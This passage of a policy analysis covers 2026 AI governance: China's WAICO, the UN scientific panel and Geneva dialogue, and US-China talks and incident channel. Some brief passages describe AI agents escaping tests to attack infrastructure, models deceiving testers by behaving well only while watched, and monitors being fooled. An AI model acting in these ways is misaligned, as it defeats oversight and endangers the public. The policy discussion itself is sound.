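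Western governments appear to have given no public reasons for staying out, nor have most of the undecided ones. The richer countries do not need training places, and they may dislike joining an organisation whose agreement stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", phrases a government can use to deflect outside criticism of its conduct. Undecided governments lose little by waiting, since the invitation remains open and the first programmes have hardly begun. These reasons are inferences, however, and in countries such as Thailand the cabinet may simply be slow to decide.

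### Open to all, and centred on Beijing

China argues that existing arrangements leave out most of the world. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented. There is truth in the second complaint, since GPAI's first 15 members included only two or three developing countries and the network of safety institutes has one. But it is odd for China to complain of fragmentation while sponsoring another organisation.

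The terms of entry support the Chinese account. GPAI admits members by consensus and considers whether they have promoted AI grounded in human rights, whereas WAICO has no known political test. Countries could also sign without leaving the Western groups. Brazil, Serbia and Senegal also belong to GPAI, and Kenya is one of the ten members of the network of safety institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. Few of these governments can have meant to join an alliance against the United States.

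Michael Caster of the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19 interprets the same facts differently in the CEIAS collection. He sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which Beijing promotes "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may run its own digital affairs largely free of international human rights law. He argues that WAICO could succeed without replacing any Western body. It could train officials, convene governments and set technical standards until Chinese practice looked like normal good practice, and its members could then argue for that practice in more influential forums. Serbia's signature worries him because it lends the project a European name.

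Blablová is less sure that WAICO is mainly about norms. She thinks it may bring together help that China already gives countries one by one, while also giving Beijing more partners, a group of governments inclined to support it at the UN, and new openings for Chinese AI. Standards might then spread through the models themselves rather than through documents. She also sees a possible safety benefit. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones, so an organisation that got them tested more rigorously would help everyone who uses them.

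The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because China's reading is about who may join WAICO and the critics' is about who runs it. Intelsat, for example, was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union while the United States held more than half the votes. WAICO has its headquarters in China, and China sets its timetable and provides most of its gifts, which would give Beijing a good deal of influence even if members had equal votes. Like GPAI, WAICO is a bloc only in a limited sense, since its sponsor wants to counter a rival's influence but many of its members just want what the sponsor is offering.

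China's offer of open models may not last. Anyone can download and run these models, and this has probably done more for poorer countries than diplomacy has, as some participants in the July discussion suggested. But Alicia García Herrero, an economist in the same CEIAS collection, points out that companies cannot charge much for models they give away, so the firms releasing them are making little profit. In July 2026 the press also reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced models. If it did, WAICO's members could be in the same position as America's allies after the order of 12 June.

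### Whether the United States would join

An American government deciding whether to join WAICO would weigh much the same considerations as China did over GPAI. WAICO offers no benefit that the United States lacks, and its members do not penalise outsiders. Joining would also look like an endorsement of Chinese leadership. The best argument for joining is influence over technical standards. If WAICO's members adopt common standards, American companies will have to meet them in a large part of the world. The United States joined GPAI partly to monitor rules of that kind.

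The absence of the United States, however, would severely weaken a safety regime. Even if every other country joined WAICO, its members would have only about a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, because the United States has the rest. WAICO could set excellent limits on frontier AI that did not cover most of the companies building it.

Graylin and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which outsiders take observer status and join technical work on how to test models. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions but wrong to favour a boycott, which would leave the whole subject of AI for developing countries to Beijing. An American ally could become an observer without a treaty vote at home, and could leave if the Council turned out to be a rubber stamp. But observers have no say in the Council's decisions, so they might lend WAICO respectability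 without changing anything. Still, WAICO is young enough for outsiders to influence how it works. The Soviet Union got its changes to the IAEA's statute while the founders were still drafting it, and WAICO's working methods are at roughly that stage, though its treaty is not.

### The scientific panel

The universal route, through the United Nations, has been open for a little over a year. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), which set the terms for the panel and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

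The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regional groups. Its co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, published in preliminary form in July 2026, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Its summary, the UN's *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), promises to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

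The report finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It argues that countries are divided by more than access to AI, since most lack the skilled people and public institutions needed to influence how it develops. One of its themes is that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is awkward for any scientific body.

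The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel. This makes the report easier for rivals to accept, but leaves governments the hard task of deciding on policies. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that the panel's report and Bengio's earlier one were moving different forums towards the same list of risks, including biological threats, cyberattacks and disruption of jobs.

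### Geneva and the American position

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most of the other groups that replied ranked safety first.

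The United States attended at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The Next Web reports that the American side also argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good. The European Union asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

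Ten days after the Geneva session ended, Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. The difference in rank is some evidence of priorities, though sending even a low-level delegation is a form of participation. The American government has treated the Dialogue differently from WAICO, and it may well prefer a forum that makes no decisions to one where China sets the agenda.

### What universal membership costs

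In a universal forum, no country has to apply for membership or judge a rival's sincerity or values. Countries with no AI industry can speak about dangers that would still affect them. Several participants in the July discussion saw Geneva as developing countries' first real opportunity to influence AI governance. Such a forum is also hard to call a bloc, so a government can accept its conclusions without seeming to give in to an opponent.

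The submissions show the drawback of including everyone from the start. Most governments have no company near the frontier, so getting AI is more urgent for them than restraining it. A forum in which they are the large majority will tend to produce training schemes and funds, as WAICO does. These are reasonable things for them to want, but they don't limit dangerous models, and nothing said in Geneva binds the few governments that could impose such a limit. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this result for an agreement that starts with everybody.

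Even this shallow arrangement may not last. The panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the July discussion described the meeting as abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific.

### The UN as a link between the others

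One of those participants proposed a more modest job for the UN, coordinating existing bodies like an orchestra conductor and writing few rules of its own. Aid would be the easiest thing to coordinate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global fund to help countries pay for skills, data and computing power, and more than 20 states, including China, have joined a UN training network. WAICO plans to do much the same work, so it and the UN could share courses and centres. Graylin and colleagues see this overlap as the main argument for treating WAICO as a complement to the UN.

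Testing would be more useful for safety, but also harder. In Shanghai, several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the IAEA and perhaps connected to the UN. Guterres, speaking at the same conference, called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. This work could begin at the International Telecommunication Union, which already works on benchmarks. At its July summit, CAICT, the Chinese testing institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests. CAICT is not a member of the network of safety institutes, but nobody can exclude it from a UN agency to which China belongs.

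A speaker at a Shanghai session on advanced AI went further and argued that countries need compatible procedures more than common laws. Each country would keep its own rules, but they would all agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a report should contain and which tests to accept. A laboratory in Shanghai and one in London could then read each other's results. Shared procedures cannot prove that the results are honest, however, and Graylin's contacts doubted that the United States would keep its side of any agreement.

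The UN also cannot make the separate bodies cooperate. Tanner and colleagues report general agreement that American engagement would improve any forum's chances, but some links between the bodies could form without that engagement. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, whose testing guidance is already public, and it could propose that guidance in Shanghai as a starting point for WAICO's technical standards.

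## 2023–2026: official and unofficial talks between the United States and China

The United States and China can also deal with each other directly, without either joining a body the other founded. Their governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024, and scientists and former officials from the two countries have met more often in private. Such talks need no entry test or voting rule, and unlike the IAEA, whose board could outvote the Soviet Union, they have no board that can outvote either side.

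### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on the dangers of AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The delegations met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, National Security Council and State Department officials led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

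Four attendees say in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because the Chinese government saw the talks as another way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate. It gave its technology ministries only a supporting role. The Americans wanted to discuss national security and advanced systems and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, brought technical experts. Chinese diplomats also used the meeting to object to American restrictions on their country's AI industry, including those on chips, which technical experts were poorly placed to address.

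In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The promise was easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither gained any means of checking on the other. The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Americans had staffed it.

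### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman described broader cooperation, saying that the two leading AI powers should work together to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

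The Carnegie Endowment points out that since Geneva, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had warned that criminals might use AI to attack American banks at scale. Both governments needed to protect their banks, so keeping such models from criminals was easier to discuss than whether AI might one day escape human control.

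Quartz (2026), citing a July Reuters report, wrote that Bessent would lead the American delegation and that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send. The two sides had partly swapped their positions from Geneva, since China was now asking for technical discussion and the United States was sending a politician. Bessent could speak for the president more credibly than a mid-level envoy, but he was also negotiating over tariffs, so a trade dispute could more easily interrupt the safety talks.

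Some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it was losing. They argued that the Trump administration had become alarmed after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026). If they were right, China drew the United States into talks by founding a competing organisation. But the dates don't fit this explanation well, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before those countries signed the WAICO agreement. China had, however, proposed the organisation a year earlier. The commentators also correctly predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the outcome of the talks.

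Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later the two presidents approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

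### Two names for one dialogue

Each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
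| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The wording is otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated it together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers use the word for machines smarter than people, but its use here does not mean that the two governments have set up talks about such machines. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese government still wrote "artificial intelligence" in its statement the next day, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026).

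The two governments could not publicly agree on what to call their subject. The different names may cause no trouble, since diplomats often let each side keep its own vocabulary, but harder definitions remain to be settled. Neither text explains what counts as an incident. The consultant Paul Triolo expected officials to begin with basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

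The American government also limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, who had presented GPAI as a defence against China in 2020 and now runs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology.

### The round due in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement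 of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. There appears to be no public record of a separate round of the AI dialogue that month, such as a list of delegates, an agenda or a statement of results. Officials may have held one privately, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen and was the obvious person to lead the American side, but neither government seems to have confirmed that he did. Neither has announced that the incident channel is working or that anybody has used it.

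The presidents did discuss AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

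Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This would go well beyond the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he gave a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under that version, a drone could still choose a target by itself in a small operation, or in a large one that a general had already ordered.

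Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the pledge, neither side had explained how it would work. Checking compliance would be difficult anyway. An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and its owner can switch between the two by changing its software.

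### What an alert would have to do

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War nuclear hotline. It addresses the risk of misunderstanding. In remarks published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, one speaker warned that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack.

Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. The American company has to notice the incident and tell its government. An official in Washington then has to decide that it is serious enough to report, and reach someone in Beijing who has the authority to delay a response. The Chinese side needs enough detail to stop the agent and to believe that nobody sent it on purpose. All this has to happen before Chinese investigators conclude that the American military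 is responsible.

Each of these steps gives an official a reason to keep quiet. A warning reveals what the model can do and where its safeguards failed, and China might use that information before the company has fixed the fault. If the agent has broken Chinese law, the warning also amounts to a confession. The Chinese government would be just as tempted to say nothing if one of its companies lost control of a model. A low threshold for alerts would help, because officials who exchange minor warnings every month reveal less with each one and get to know their counterparts.

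In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body for this work, modeled on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some use in them.

Talks on this model can also fail. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides did not resume them until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a favour to be withdrawn to show displeasure, which makes a channel least dependable in a crisis. According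 to ABC News, the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, so the AI channel would at least not be the only one.

### The scientists' red lines

Private talks have continued between rounds of official ones. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell brought together researchers from China and the West. In its first statement, the group asked governments to register the most capable models and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

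At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. The fifth is that no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

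Testers could not enforce the other lines without the fifth, because a model that recognised a test and behaved well until it ended would pass. At later meetings, in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, the scientists therefore put more weight on how developers could prove that a system was safe and how outsiders could verify the proof.

These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, but the participants publish joint statements and rarely try to keep their conclusions private. Their effect on governments is hard to trace. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named several of the same dangers in their statement, but companies and governments were already discussing those dangers, and China did not join the statement. No published letter links the scientists' proposal to a leader's decision, as Khrushchev's 1962 letter did for the sealed seismic stations.

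The clearer connection is through the scientists who took part. Yao is also a prominent member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which asked for red lines when it appeared in Paris. Bengio went on to lead the international scientific report and co-chair the UN's panel. The dialogues gave these scientists practice in agreeing on a text before their governments gave them official work.

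Other unofficial talks involve people closer to government. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 30 people in Dubai in November 2025, including Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defence. They worked through scenarios, tried to sort AI risks into tiers, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control", which the Geneva delegations had discussed without understanding each other. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that AI was also on the agenda of an August 2026 dialogue in Beijing. It was a *track 1.5* dialogue, which mixes serving officials with outside experts.

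### Work that rivals can safely share

Experts from both countries may agree that a danger is real and still be unable to work on it together, because a method for making AI safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues consider the risks of each kind of joint research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities, either everywhere or mainly in the rival's laboratories. It might also expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

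On these criteria, they find verification research and writing shared protocols the most suitable. Verification research especially benefits from being done jointly, because each government has to trust the finished device. If only American engineers designed a monitor for Chinese data centres, China would suspect it of spying, and if only Chinese engineers designed it, the Americans would suspect that it could be fooled. If two teams build and attack the same prototype, each can look for anything the other has hidden in it.

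Joint research on monitoring AI chips also carries a risk, because the researchers may learn how to break into the chips. The partners would do better to work on purpose-built hardware than on chips already in use. Joint testing of models is harder to recommend, because the safest faults to test for, such as false or biased answers, are not the ones that frighten governments most.

This ranking measures how safe the cooperation would be, not how much danger it would remove. A shared protocol for reporting accidents carries little risk but might prevent few accidents. Verification scores well on both safety and danger removed, but only if the two governments later agree on something to verify.

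### Safety in parallel

In July 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed "AI safety in parallel", which would require less of both governments. Each country would regulate and test its own models for its own reasons, and the two would exchange what they learn. For instance, if Chinese testers found a better way to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, they could share it without giving Americans access to a laboratory or waiting for a treaty.

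The proposal fits the politics of 2026 unusually well because Trump can tell voters that he has accepted no foreign control over American AI, and Xi can say the same about Chinese AI. Bessent already expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing, which is close to what the proposal involves. The proposal would also survive a breakdown in talks better than a joint project would, since each country would still have its own rules and testers. Tegmark's plan for national safety standards also relies on each country's self-interest, though his standards would be binding.

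Parallel action works best against dangers that a country mainly brings on itself. A government has strong reason to stop a domestic model from helping terrorists, whatever its rival does. It has much less reason to slow its most advanced research alone, because the rival might use the delay to get ahead. The two sides might also adopt similar rules but enforce them very differently, and exchanging lessons gives neither the right to check the other's enforcement. Sheehan's approach could therefore improve safety considerably in the next few years without slowing the race between the two countries.

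The exchange would also give each side some evidence of the other's intentions. If one side regularly shares methods that work when the other tries them, its claims to care about safety become more believable. Sending only press releases would suggest that it cares less than it claims.

### Signs of concern and reasons for doubt

Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly regarded runaway AI as an academic subject. But in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance that described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

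The party uses *Qiushi* to tell its own officials how to think about a subject, so the essay carries more weight than a professor's speech and is hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. But it does not commit the government to anything, and it appeared in the month when China ratified the WAICO agreement and hosted Trump. A warning about global risks also served Chinese diplomacy at that time. The two motives are compatible, since leaders who are worried about AI would still want the organisation that deals with it to be in Shanghai.

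The American record is just as mixed. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips that China can buy under licence, while they try to develop their own. If Chinese companies don't want the chips, the United States cannot trade them for safety promises.

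All this makes friendly statements poor evidence of good faith, but it does not prove bad faith, since states can compete over chips while warning each other about accidents. Kydd's argument about NATO applicants suggests looking for sacrifices that a government only pretending to cooperate would not make. For example, China might hold back a profitable open model that failed a safety test on biological weapons, or the United States might use the new channel to report an embarrassing failure at one of its leading companies. Neither government has publicly done anything like this.

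Even if the leaders are sincere, their successors may not follow through. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but his term ends in January 2029. Biden's channel did not outlast his presidency, and the new one may not outlast Trump's if it depends on two presidents and a treasury secretary. Wang Zichen, a policy expert in Beijing, was more hopeful. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, he described September's emphasis on working-level talks as an apparent effort to make the present stability more durable. That would require career officials with the authority to keep talking, and Asia Society could not clearly identify such officials in either capital.

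### Two states and everyone else

An understanding between the United States and China could make it easier for wider bodies, such as the network of AI safety institutes, to admit China. Western governments that worry about admitting it would have less to fear if American and Chinese officials were already exchanging testing methods.

The 1963 nuclear test ban is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it and opened it to every other country within days, and most governments soon signed. But France and China, which were building their own arsenals and had taken no part in the negotiations, refused. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be written by the two countries most likely to refuse one, so other countries would find it harder to undermine, though they might still resent having no say in it.

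The channel could also make wider bodies seem unnecessary, at least in Washington. If American officials can get what they most want from Beijing directly, they have less reason to seek China's admission to such bodies. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that some of them would welcome this. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, where both countries already have seats, not to govern AI.

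Other countries would then depend on what the two powers chose to tell them. A model that escaped its developer's control in California or Hangzhou could shut down hospitals in Nairobi as easily as in Shanghai, but neither the American nor the Chinese text provides for warning third countries. The United States could pass alerts to its partners in the safety network, and China could pass them to WAICO's members, but each group would receive the version its sponsor preferred.

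A common definition of an AI incident would be easier to share across institutions than the alerts. The safety institutes could use it in their guidance, and WAICO could adopt it as a technical standard, without either admitting new members. The United States and China have not yet published such a definition.
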